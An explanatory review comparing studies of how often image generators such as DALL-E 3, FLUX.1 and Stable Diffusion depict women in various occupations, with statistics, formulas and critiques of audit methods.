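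Earlier messages in a chat may also have contributed to the disagreement. In one of OpenAI's examples, the chat's context could allow a request for four pictures of the same scene to bypass the diversity instructions. If Leppälampi and colleagues made many pictures in one long chat, several pictures of men in a row could have led to more. Account settings or location could also have differed, but there is no evidence that they did.

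### Why the API overshot

The diversity instructions that Leben extracted required equal probability only among descents. For gender, they set no target, such as an even split, and required only that people in one occupation not all be the same.

Such a rule is also hard to follow one prompt at a time, as is the diversity prompt that Raza and colleagues tested. A language model given "a surgeon" and an instruction to avoid the traditional bias can satisfy both by describing a woman, and it may do so for all 50 of 50 requests.

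This account assumes that the API's instructions resembled the ones ChatGPT had in December 2023. OpenAI has not published the API's instructions, but the rewritten doctor prompts are consistent with this assumption, since both specify a descent and a gender.

If this explanation is right, the API's pictures should follow job stereotypes less closely, and they did. Hammad and Sowah found that 82% of the surgeons were women, close to the 84% implied for nurses. In pictures from Stable Cascade, all the surgeons were men and all the nurses were women. Rewriting had removed most of that contrast and introduced a bias toward women in nearly every job.

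Hammad and Sowah ask whether DALL-E 3 was "over-correcting". It clearly was relative to the workforce, where they put women at 5.8% of airline pilots, 16.9% of NASA's astronauts and 30% of scientists, far below the shares in the images. Relative to an even split, it had replaced one gender imbalance with another.

Conitzer and Leben illustrate the choice with the example of Black doctors in America. A provider could show each group in equal numbers, match the general population, match the profession or do nothing. They think the best options are matching the profession, which shows the world as it is, and matching the population, which shows it as it ought to be. Auditors use the same two baselines for gender, and the API's pictures matched neither.

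### OpenAI's own count

OpenAI published its 2025 figures to compare DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's image generation. The test prompts did not specify gender and described either one person, such as "a doctor", or a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times.

| | One person: DALL-E 3 | One person: GPT-4o | Groups: DALL-E 3 | Groups: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
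| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Average entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Entropy measures how mixed the results are. For a share *p* of women, it is:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when everybody has the same gender and 1 for an even split. A uniform 14% share of women would give an entropy of 0.58, but DALL-E 3's average for individuals was only 0.17, so gender varied little among its pictures for any one prompt. For 65% of the prompts, all 20 attempts gave the same gender, compared with about 5% if every prompt had a 14% chance of producing a woman on each attempt.

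With most of OpenAI's prompts, a user who asked again would have got the same gender. Of the scientists in Hammad and Sowah's images, 76% were women, which gives an entropy of 0.80. The API's pictures differed from the chat model's both in which gender was more common and in how much gender varied within a profession. Both differences would be expected if something was choosing a gender separately for each picture.

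The 86% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the female default that OpenAI reported in 2023, which covered whatever its test users requested. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 2025 prompts named an occupation, so the two results can't be compared closely.

GPT-4o's image generation was better on every measure in the table, though for individuals the improvement was modest. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still favoured men and planned to add more diverse examples late in training. OpenAI also tested whether the models changed people's characteristics when the context had already determined them, as with the founding fathers. DALL-E 3 got these right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%, so GPT-4o produced more variety without making more historical errors.

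OpenAI's later documents, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, report how often the models produced sexual, violent or hateful pictures, but not how many men and women they draw, so users can't tell whether the progress of 2025 continued.

Prompt rewriting has continued after DALL-E 3. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's current API revises image prompts and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". An auditor who saves that field can count genders separately in the text and the images, and so tell whether the model that rewrote the prompt or the model that made the image chose the gender.

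### Groups of cardiologists

In OpenAI's test, the share of women in DALL-E 3's images was more than twice as high for groups as for individuals. A description of one person must specify one gender or leave it open, but a description of a group can mention both men and women. A version of ChatGPT's instructions published by The Decoder also allowed it to use the words "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three people.

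This makes it risky to combine portraits and groups, as Currie and colleagues (2024) did in an audit of cardiologists. They used DALL-E 3 to generate 44 pictures, 32 showing one person and 12 showing between 7 and 17 people. Three reviewers labelled the pictures independently. Of the 143 cardiologists, 123 (86%) were men.

The 86% share of men happens to equal OpenAI's figure for individuals, but the two numbers measure different things. The 12 group pictures contained 111 of the 143 people, so the result mostly describes those 12 pictures. OpenAI's figure for groups was 61% men, and the higher share here suggests that the profession made a difference.

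Currie and colleagues found no significant difference in gender balance between their DALL-E 3 images and Australia's cardiologists (*p* = 0.73). They still call the result a gender bias, because such images are of little use for attracting women to a field that has few of them. The audit is therefore evidence that DALL-E 3 reproduced an existing imbalance, but it doesn't show that the model amplified it.

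The Magdeburg audit, which also requested groups, got 33% women from its English prompts for STEM and social jobs combined. That is close to OpenAI's 35%, though the two sets of prompts cover different jobs.

### Two people with different jobs

Gender balance in single-person images can disappear when a second person is added. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested this with 20 jobs stereotyped as male and 20 stereotyped as female. They first asked DALL-E 3 for three single-person images per job. They then paired every male-typed job with every female-typed one in both left-to-right orders, making 800 prompts, such as one for a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. Three people recruited online labelled each figure, and they agreed closely.

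Wan and Chang also paired powerful roles with junior ones in the same line of work, such as an accounting manager with an accounting assistant. Their stereotype score is the percentage of people who fit the stereotype minus the percentage who don't. For male-typed jobs, it was −30 in portraits and +49.74 in pairs. The table converts their scores into female shares.

| Job or role | One person: women | Two people: women |
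|---|---|---|
| Male-typed jobs | 65% | 25% |
| Female-typed jobs | 75% | 73% |
| Powerful roles | 64% | 40% |
| Junior roles | 69% | 59% |

In portraits, DALL-E 3 drew mostly women in both kinds of job, much as Hammad and Sowah found with the API. Across all 40 jobs, 84 of the 120 people (70%) were women. In the pairs, women made up 49% of the people, but the gap in female share between the two kinds of job grew from 10 percentage points in the portraits to 47, almost entirely because men replaced women in male-typed jobs.

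One possible reason is that when a prompt asks for two people, the language model that rewrites it tends to make them a man and a woman, then assigns their jobs by stereotype. When the prompt has only one person, there are no jobs to divide between a man and a woman. This is a guess, but it could be checked against the rewritten prompts.

Wan and Chang tried to reduce stereotyping in the pairs by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either job, whatever their gender. The stereotype score fell from 92 to 26 for the most stereotyped jobs. It fell from 19 to −11 for powerful and junior roles, a slight reversal of the stereotype.

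Their FairCritic system was more successful. In it, a second model, GPT-4 with vision, checked several finished pictures for bias and wrote extra guidelines for the next ones. One round lowered the score for jobs from 47 to 2 and the score for roles from 19 to 5. Unlike the rewriting in DALL-E 3's API, the critic had access to the pictures already generated, so it could correct the mixture across pictures and not only the next prompt.

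## What audits of FLUX found in engineering, medicine and care

Results differ almost as much between audits of FLUX.1 as between audits of DALL-E 3. In the Magdeburg audit, English prompts for groups of STEM workers gave 26% women. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025), prompts for portraits of surgeons gave 83% women. Hidden prompt rewriting can't explain the surgeon result, because the researchers ran the model on their own computers. The results probably differ mostly because the audits tested different occupations. FLUX.1 draws mostly men for most male-dominated jobs, but surgeons and a few other health-care workers are exceptions.

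### Running FLUX.1 locally

Researchers who download FLUX.1's weights avoid hidden prompt rewriting and can keep the settings and model version constant. The same prompt, settings and starting noise should then produce nearly the same picture years later.

Vandewiele and colleagues left out DALL-E 3 because its hidden settings could change without users knowing. They ran six open models in ComfyUI, an open-source program for image generation, and published their settings. For FLUX.1 [dev], they used 20 denoising steps and weights compressed to eight bits per number. The published settings don't include the starting noise, so another team could check the percentages but not recreate individual pictures. People who use FLUX.1 through a website that rewrites prompts could see a different mix of men and women than the audit found.

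FLUX.1 [dev] has two text encoders, T5 and CLIP (Sambandham and Schön, 2026, *Embedding Arithmetic*). T5 turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors that carry its detailed wording, while CLIP condenses the whole prompt into one vector. Sambandham and Schön argue that the CLIP vector carries general features of the picture, including the apparent gender of the people in it.

Outsiders can audit [dev] and [schnell] this way but not [pro], whose weights Black Forest Labs never released. In practice, the two open versions differ mainly in speed. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, [schnell] made each image in 4 denoising steps, while the standard open version, which must be [dev], took 50.

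### Five hospital roles

Vandewiele and colleagues used six models to generate portraits of cardiologists, hospital directors, nurses, paramedics and surgeons. They asked for portraits because "a surgeon" alone often produced several people. Each prompt described the portrait with either no adjective or one of "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral". The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, occupation and wording, 15,000 in total, and labelled them by eye. They replaced 68 that showed nobody or showed both a man and a woman, too few to affect the results. Surgical masks hid some faces, and although the raters agreed on all of those pictures, they could have made the same wrong guess.

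On average across the five versions of the prompt, FLUX.1 [dev] drew 100% of nurses, 91% of paramedics, 83% of hospital directors, 77% of surgeons and 27% of cardiologists as women. According to the paper's abstract, all six models drew surgeons mostly as men, but the paper's counts contradict this for FLUX.1 [dev].

These averages include requests for "beautiful" portraits, so the prompts without a description are a better guide to the model's default. The table gives the female share for those prompts and the MAD calculated from them.

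| Model | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 10% | 80% | 96% | 83% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 16% | 18% | 0% | 100% | 0.43 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 1% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1% | 1% | 21% | 2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.49 |
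| Qwen-Image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

Overall, women appeared in 74% of FLUX.1 [dev]'s pictures and in 20% to 27% of the other models' pictures. Its MAD is only slightly lower than theirs, which means its pictures of each job were nearly as skewed towards one gender, but more often towards women.

Vandewiele and colleagues cite a figure of 17% women among British surgeons. Five of the models showed an even smaller share of women, while FLUX.1 [dev] nearly reversed the real ratio, showing mostly women.

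The contrast between surgeons and cardiologists is hard to explain. Both are specialist doctors, and the two prompts differed only in the job title. With 100 pictures of each, the margins of error are about 7 points or less, so the 73-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The training pictures may be the cause, but Black Forest Labs has not published them. An audit that tested only one kind of doctor would have been very misleading about how FLUX.1 [dev] depicts medicine.

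Describing the portrait changed the result a lot for some jobs. The next table gives FLUX.1 [dev]'s female share under each description.

| Role | None | "Neutral" | "Aesthetic" | "Beautiful" | "Corporate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 10% | 21% | 42% | 57% | 4% |
| Hospital director | 80% | 89% | 91% | 98% | 59% |
| Paramedic | 96% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 63% |
| Surgeon | 83% | 83% | 93% | 95% | 33% |
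| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of men among surgeons ranged from 5% when the prompt included "beautiful" to 67% when it included "corporate". Someone making a company brochure might add "corporate" only to change the style of the picture and get twice as many men as women. Adding "neutral" made little difference. Its largest effect was on cardiologists, and that could be chance because the table allows so many comparisons.

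All 3,000 pictures of nurses from the six models showed women, whatever the description. The descriptions barely changed the female share in Qwen-Image's pictures of any job except paramedic, where "beautiful" raised it from 0% to 33%.

### Hundreds of jobs compared with the American workforce

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* gives a broader view of how FLUX.1 treats jobs than five hospital roles can, because it covered all 575 occupations on a list from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researchers asked for "a person working as" each one, then replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". They generated 40 pictures per model with each wording.

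A vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, labelled the gender of the people in the images. It made one mistake on 229 images that human annotators had already labelled. The researchers discarded images that contained both men and women, which makes the study less informative about mixed groups. For the standard open version of FLUX.1, they kept about 111,000 images of 574 occupations.

For each of the 365 occupations with workforce figures, the researchers checked whether the pictures amplified the majority gender's share. They published the results as percentages of all 365 jobs. The table converts these results into counts and into percentages of each group.

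| Model | Amplified, of 187 male-majority jobs | Amplified, of 178 female-majority jobs |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 161 (86%) | 108 (61%) |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 165 (88%) | 113 (63%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 159 (85%) | 94 (53%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 148 (79%) | 75 (42%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 153 (82%) | 73 (41%) |

Both versions of FLUX.1 increased the majority gender's share more often than they reduced it, in male-majority and female-majority jobs alike. The effect was much more consistent in male-majority jobs.

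The count doesn't measure how large the amplification was, since an increase of one percentage point counts the same as an increase of 40. But FLUX.1 [dev] must have drawn mostly men in at least 161 of the 187 male-majority jobs, because the male share rose in those jobs and was already above half. That leaves at most 26 where it could have drawn mostly women, so a result like the one for surgeons must be fairly unusual.

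The study's figures for groups of similar jobs are averages over all five models:

- Nursing jobs had 96% women, social jobs 90% and care jobs 86%.
- Construction, woodworking, vehicle and rail jobs had about 1% women, and installers practically none.

FLUX.1's figures are probably similar, because all five models ranked the occupations in much the same order. However, the groups at the male end of that ranking are manual trades, so they are weak evidence about engineers with degrees. There is less direct evidence on FLUX.1 and engineering. When Raza and colleagues asked FLUX.1 [dev] for software engineers, none of the pictures showed a woman, but they made at most ten.

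For teaching, the study reports 63% women, again averaged over the five models. Its prompts described activities, such as a person who is teaching, rather than using the job title "teacher". Raza and colleagues requested ten pictures of teachers from FLUX.1 [dev] and got 90% women.

FLUX.1 [dev] also reversed the real majority among dentists. About 40% of American dentists are women, but women made up at least 70% of the dentists it generated. The share of women was below 70% for FLUX.1 [schnell].

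### Changing the default inside the model

Sambandham and Schön measured FLUX.1 [dev]'s defaults and then tried to shift them without retraining the model or changing the prompt. They worked on the CLIP vector:

1. They took ten professions, including doctor, engineer, teacher and mechanic, and computed the CLIP vector for each prompt with and without the word "female".
2. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the ten differences, which gave a general direction for "female". They did the same for "male".
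3. For each new picture, they picked one of the two directions at random and added it to the prompt's own vector.

The changed vector is:

new vector = prompt vector + *α* × direction

*α* sets the strength of the push. Tests of the method covered four jobs, using the prompt "A photo portrait of a..." and 100 pictures each time. FairFace labelled the results. In a separate check on FLUX.1 portraits whose prompts specified the person's gender, FairFace made no gender errors.

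They report their results as entropy, where 1 means an even gender split. The table converts their figures for *α* = 1.25 into roughly how many people per 100 are of the less common gender.

| Job | Default: entropy | Default: rarer gender per 100 | After the change: entropy | After the change: rarer gender per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 | 11 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 | 8 | 0.99 | 44 |
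| Mechanic | 0.08 | 1 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Nurse | 0.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 37 |

Sambandham and Schön describe mechanics as skewed towards men, and nurses and flight attendants as skewed towards women, although entropy does not show which gender is rarer. In a further test, they found severe gender bias in FLUX.1 [dev]'s default pictures of carpenters and judges.

They also varied the strength of the push, *α*, for two jobs. Carpenters changed from men to women at an *α* of about 0.75, while nurses needed twice as strong a push, about 1.5, to change from women to men. Above an *α* of 3, the people stopped looking like carpenters or nurses. At the strength used in the table, a score for how well the pictures fit the job fell only from 0.64 to 0.61 for mechanics and hardly changed for the other three jobs.

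Sambandham and Schön needed to average the direction over several professions. When they computed it from mechanics alone, 96% of the carpenters were still men.

The experiment shows that changing the CLIP vector is enough to override a strong default, even when the T5 vectors stay the same. It doesn't prove that the stereotype comes from CLIP, because a strong shift towards "female" could override a male default from any source. The even split comes from the random choice in the third step, which automatically does the same thing as a user tossing a coin before asking for a male or female engineer.

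The method is also less suited to images of groups. One vector describes the whole picture, so shifting it towards "female" could turn an entire team of doctors into women.

### Why FLUX.1 draws male STEM groups and female surgeons

The mix of occupations is the best-supported of four possible explanations. FLUX.1 [dev] drew mostly men in at least 161 male-majority jobs, so a list of 50 scientific and technical occupations should give a male majority overall. If it drew 5% women in 38 of the Magdeburg audit's STEM jobs and 90% in the other 12, and each job had the same number of images, the total would be 25%, close to the audit's 26%. The split between 38 and 12 is invented, but it shows that the two results can both be right.

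When Wei and colleagues requested neutral faces, FLUX was one of the four models that drew a much higher proportion of men than there is in the world's population. The results therefore also rule out a general tendency to draw women.

A second possibility is that portrait prompts tend to produce women and group prompts tend to produce men. A "photo portrait" of a mechanic almost always showed a man, so the portrait format isn't enough on its own, but it could still make a difference in jobs less strongly tied to one gender. The female majority that Klassert and colleagues got from FLUX.1 [dev] came mostly from prompts for a single face. The effect of the format is still unknown, but their released pictures also include groups, so anyone could compare the two formats job by job.

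Words about style have a proven effect, but they can't explain the female majority among surgeons, which appeared without any of the four descriptions. Vandewiele and colleagues began every prompt with "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR" to prevent cartoons, while the Magdeburg prompts contained no such words. Phrases like these may be more common in captions of glamorous pictures of women, which would raise the female share in every job. This is speculation, but it could easily be tested by running the same prompts without the opening phrase.

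The model version is the hardest explanation to assess because the one used in Magdeburg is unknown. If it was [schnell], the version probably matters little, since [dev] and [schnell] amplified the majority in nearly the same number of jobs, although they can still differ on a single occupation, as they did for dentists. If it was [pro], there is no comparable audit, and a service that provided access to it could also have changed the prompts. The studies of [dev] also used different numbers of denoising steps, from 20 to 50, and none tested whether this affects the gender of the people in the images.

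### What is known about FLUX.2

As of December 2026, no audit seems to have counted how many men and women FLUX.2 generates by default for different occupations, though one may have gone unnoticed. Two recent studies come close to doing this.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators, including FLUX.2 and two smaller versions, on eight occupations, among them doctor, nurse and construction worker. Because the researchers were measuring attractiveness, their main prompts specified a man or a woman, so those pictures can't show how often FLUX depicts each sex by default. They also made some pictures without specifying the sex, which could be used to count men and women if someone labelled them.

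Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmergencyBias*, did leave gender open, but in scenes such as fires, floods and car accidents. They measured how far the gender split was from even, separately for the person in danger and the nearest bystander, and averaged the two. On a scale from 0 to 50, FLUX.1 [dev] scored 44.6, meaning the more common gender made up about 95% of the people in its pictures, and FLUX.2 [pro] scored 30, or 80%. Across all seven generators in the study, most people in both roles were men.

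The improvement may not carry over to occupations. The comparison is also between a downloadable model and a paid one, so the newer generation may not be the only reason for the difference. Newer models are not always less skewed. Gupta and Brown found that Stable Diffusion XL had a stronger gender skew than the older version 1.5, although the later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was less skewed than XL.

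## Comparison with earlier studies and with the real workforce

Researchers have compared the workers in AI-generated images with the real workforce since at least 2022, beginning with Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Most found too few women in technical jobs, and *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* later found the same for FLUX.1. Results differ for nurses, teachers and social workers, where some researchers found even more women than the workforce has and others found far fewer. This is partly because researchers use "bias" for two different patterns.

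### Exaggerated stereotypes and male defaults

A generator exaggerates stereotypes if it overrepresents whichever gender is already the majority in each job, drawing a larger share of male engineers and female nurses than the workforce has. It has a male default if it overrepresents men in every job, including nursing and teaching. Both patterns produce too many male engineers, so auditors need to include jobs in which women are at least half the workforce to tell the two apart.

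One formula describes both:

ln(women drawn / men drawn) = *d* + *s* × ln(women employed / men employed)

A generator that matches the workforce's gender balance has *d* = 0 and *s* = 1. A male default makes *d* negative, and exaggerated stereotypes make *s* larger than 1. The table shows how each would change the gender balance in images of three jobs, using American workforce figures from Gupta and Brown.

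| Women | Engineers | Scientists | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 16% | 48% | 87% |
| Exaggerated stereotypes (*s* = 2, *d* = 0) | 4% | 46% | 98% |
| Male default (*s* = 1, *d* = −1.1) | 6% | 24% | 69% |

The engineers look almost the same in both cases, while the nurses differ by 29 points. Real generators can have both patterns at once.

### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

Some of the best-known evidence of exaggerated stereotypes comes from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They labelled each face male or female by whether its CLIP vector was closer to the average for photographs of men or of women. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was labelled female, while software developers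 and chefs were labelled male far more often than they are in the American workforce. The researchers chose some of the ten jobs because their real workforce was so unbalanced, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary jobs.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, covered 146 occupations and found something closer to a male default. They didn't want to assign a gender to invented people, so they worked indirectly:

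1. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that varied the words for gender and ethnicity, such as "woman" or "Latino".
2. Software sorted these pictures into 24 clusters of similar images.
3. They generated portraits for each occupation and recorded which cluster each one fell into.

The table gives the share of portraits that fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender words. It groups the occupations into fifths by the share of women in the American workforce.

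| Occupations | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

In 14 of the 15 cases, the generators drew a smaller share of women than the workforce has. Fitting the formula to these averages gives an *s* of 0.91 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.93 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.04 for DALL-E 2, so the contrast between jobs was about as strong as in real life. But the fitted lines are shifted towards men. For a job with equal numbers of men and women, they predict 39% women in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 32% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 11% from DALL-E 2.

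A second method, in which Luccioni and colleagues had software caption the portraits, gave similar totals. Women made up 38%, 33% and 20% of the gendered mentions for the three generators, compared with averages of 39%, 34% and 18% in the table.

These results don't rule out exaggeration in individual jobs. Bianchi and colleagues found that all of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of nurses showed women, but the model's average share of women could still be below the workforce's if it showed too few women in other jobs. The widest shortfalls that Luccioni and colleagues report are in office and sales work, where the shares of women among clerks, data entry keyers and real estate brokers were each more than 50 percentage points lower in the images than in the workforce.

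For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) had three online workers label each picture and used the majority label. DALL-E 2 showed almost no women as computer programmers or CEOs, and Stable Diffusion v1 showed almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. DALL-E 2 also showed a larger share of women among primary school teachers than the workforce has, exaggerating the stereotype. But Stable Diffusion overrepresented women among pilots and police officers, which goes against the stereotype.

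The gender split came within 5 percentage points of the real workforce's for only eight of the 43 occupations in DALL-E 2's pictures and seven in Stable Diffusion's. With 50 pictures per job, chance variation means that a generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would come that close to an evenly split workforce only about half the time. Even so, eight out of 43 is far too few for chance to explain.

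Naik and Nushi also tried the prompt "person", which is probably the most direct test of a default gender. DALL-E 2 drew 70% men, while Stable Diffusion drew 66% women. So the older Stable Diffusion may have tended to draw men only when the prompt named a job.

Stable Diffusion v1 didn't always produce the gender named in the prompt. FairFace classified 60% of the pictures for "a male administrative assistant" as showing women, and 24% of those for "a female police officer" as showing men. FairFace sometimes misclassifies women as men, which may account for part of the second figure, but it rarely misclassifies men as women, so the stereotype about assistants apparently overrode the prompt.

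The evidence on DALL-E 2 conflicts. Bianchi and colleagues saw both masculine and feminine features in its pictures of workers and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Two studies that used the API, one by Naik and Nushi and the other by Luccioni and colleagues, got strongly male results in many jobs. OpenAI announced a technique for more diverse pictures in July 2022, and Luccioni and colleagues warn that they couldn't tell whether it had altered their prompts. If the website applied this technique and the API did not, that would explain the conflict. With DALL-E 3, however, the API apparently produced more women than the website did.

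Ordinary image search seems to have reflected the real workforce more closely than these generators. Naik and Nushi cite earlier research finding that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its image search results.

### Science and art

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, looked for the stereotype that links science with men and art with women. Their method adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair such ideas. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a person studying" a science or an art, then replaced "person" with words such as "man" or "girl". CLIP vectors showed whether the neutral pictures looked more like the male or the female versions:

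association = (science: similarity to male − similarity to female) − (art: similarity to male − similarity to female)

The result was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.200). The effect size was 0.193, meaning the two averages were about a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The same test for careers against family gave an effect size of 0.639 and a *p*-value below 0.001.

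Wang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the model doesn't have the science bias found in people. Three students who looked at some of the pictures judged 75% of the science ones to be more closely associated with men, compared with 30% of the art ones. This 45-point gap is larger than the 35-point gap for careers and family. They also note that almost all of their example pictures for science show boys. CLIP compares whole pictures, so differences between objects such as telescopes and paintbrushes may have outweighed differences between the people.

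The test would also miss a male default, because the two halves of the formula would cancel out if a generator drew boys for both science and art. Its prompts also describe activities such as studying astronomy, rather than jobs. When the researchers tested occupations, they found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 associated computer programmers with men, and elementary school teachers and librarians with women. It also associated chemists with women, so its stereotypes did not always follow the divide between STEM and other work.

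### How much exaggeration comes from the model?

Bianchi and colleagues compared generated images with the workforce. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerated the bias in its training images. They could check this because the training images came from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web.

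They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts per occupation. For comparison, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. They then calculated:

amplification = |generated female share − 50| − |training female share − 50|

The average figure of 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may overstate how much the model amplified the bias in its training data, because about 60% of the training captions stated a gender, while the prompts never did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated the gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics.

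For example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones. Among training pictures whose captions stated a gender, 40% showed women. Among the rest, the share was 10%, the same as in the generated pictures. The model had learned that engineers are usually men when the caption doesn't mention gender.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. In one version they removed captions with gender words, in another they kept only the 500 captions that a language model rated most similar to the prompt, and in a third they did both.

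| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained, but the amount depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The larger figure matters because portrait prompts are common in audits.

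The researchers also used the training captions themselves as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. The figure is this low partly because many of these captions specified a gender. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions without gender words.

This convincingly explains where much of the exaggeration comes from, but it doesn't make the pictures any closer to the workforce. Someone who types "engineer" still gets women 10% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues also distinguish between the two baselines, which they say are useful for different questions.

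Their measure also excludes occupations in which women were the majority in the training pictures but a minority in the generated ones, which are the clearest cases of a male default. The 4.35 points therefore measure only how much the generated pictures exaggerate a gender imbalance already present in the training pictures.

Later researchers have taken the warning about captions seriously. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studies Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers but gives no LAION baseline, because captions and prompts differ too much to compare. It measures only how the bias changes with the generation settings.

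### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown's 2026 audit found a strong male default. Their 8,000 pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium.

| Occupation | Men in the workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 84% | 96–97% |
| Programmer | 78% | 97–100% |
| Scientist | 52% | 82–99% |
| Teacher | 26% | 76–83% in three versions, 45% in 3 Medium |
| Social worker | 18% | 71–80% in three versions, 45% in 3 Medium |
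| Nurse | 13% | 35–42% |

The images of engineers would fit either pattern, but those of teachers and social workers fit only a male default. Across the ten historically female occupations, 57.6% of the images showed men. Compared with the real workforce, Stable Diffusion 1.5 underrepresented women by 41 percentage points in these occupations and by only about 13 in the historically male ones, where women's smaller share of the workforce left less room for a shortfall.

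The results for nurses are a reason to doubt these numbers. Bianchi and colleagues found only women among Stable Diffusion 1.4's nurses, and Naik and Nushi's human raters found almost only women in pictures from version 1. For Stable Diffusion XL, Vandewiele and colleagues labelled the pictures by eye and classed every nurse as a woman, while Gupta and Brown report 40% men. The prompts differed, but a more likely explanation is that DeepFace, the software that labelled Gupta and Brown's pictures, misclassified many women as men.

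If all their nurses were really women, DeepFace recognised only about 60% of them. Assuming the same error rate for other jobs, and no errors for men, changes the results considerably:

- Social workers in the three older versions would be 33–48% women, compared with 82% of the workforce.
- Teachers would be 28–40% women, compared with 74%.
- The historically female jobs together would be about 71% women, so the male majority would disappear.

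This correction would also bring Gupta and Brown's results closer to those of *Stable Bias*, which found that women were 69% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for the two fifths of occupations with the highest shares of women. Gupta and Brown's uncorrected figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 40% in historically female jobs.

The study's own check of 50 pictures found only two errors. If errors were as common as the results for nurses suggest, the check should have found about eight, and two or fewer would be very unlikely. DeepFace may have done worse with nurses than with other workers. The tendency to show teachers and social workers as men is probably real, but smaller than the published figures suggest.

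Comparisons between versions are safer because DeepFace labelled the images from all of them. In the historically female jobs, the share of men fell from 65.5% in Stable Diffusion XL to 45.2% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The improvement was uneven, as the share of men among pilots rose from 80–88% in the older versions to 98% in 3 Medium, above the 91% in the real workforce.

Gupta and Brown also generated 20 pictures for each of five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Men were 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners, 35% of the nurses and all of the construction workers. Women were 20% of the programmers, close to the 22% among real programmers, compared with at most 3% in Stable Diffusion's images.

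The comparison is too small to support much more than that. Several of the percentages have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and all the pictures came from a single prompt wording. GPT-image-1's pictures were also larger, which could have affected DeepFace's results. The paper gives an overall figure of 68.5% men, but its five percentages average 70%. It also describes the five jobs as the ones that Stable Diffusion stereotyped most, although its results show a much stronger skew for engineers than for nurses.

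### Benchmarks of newer generators

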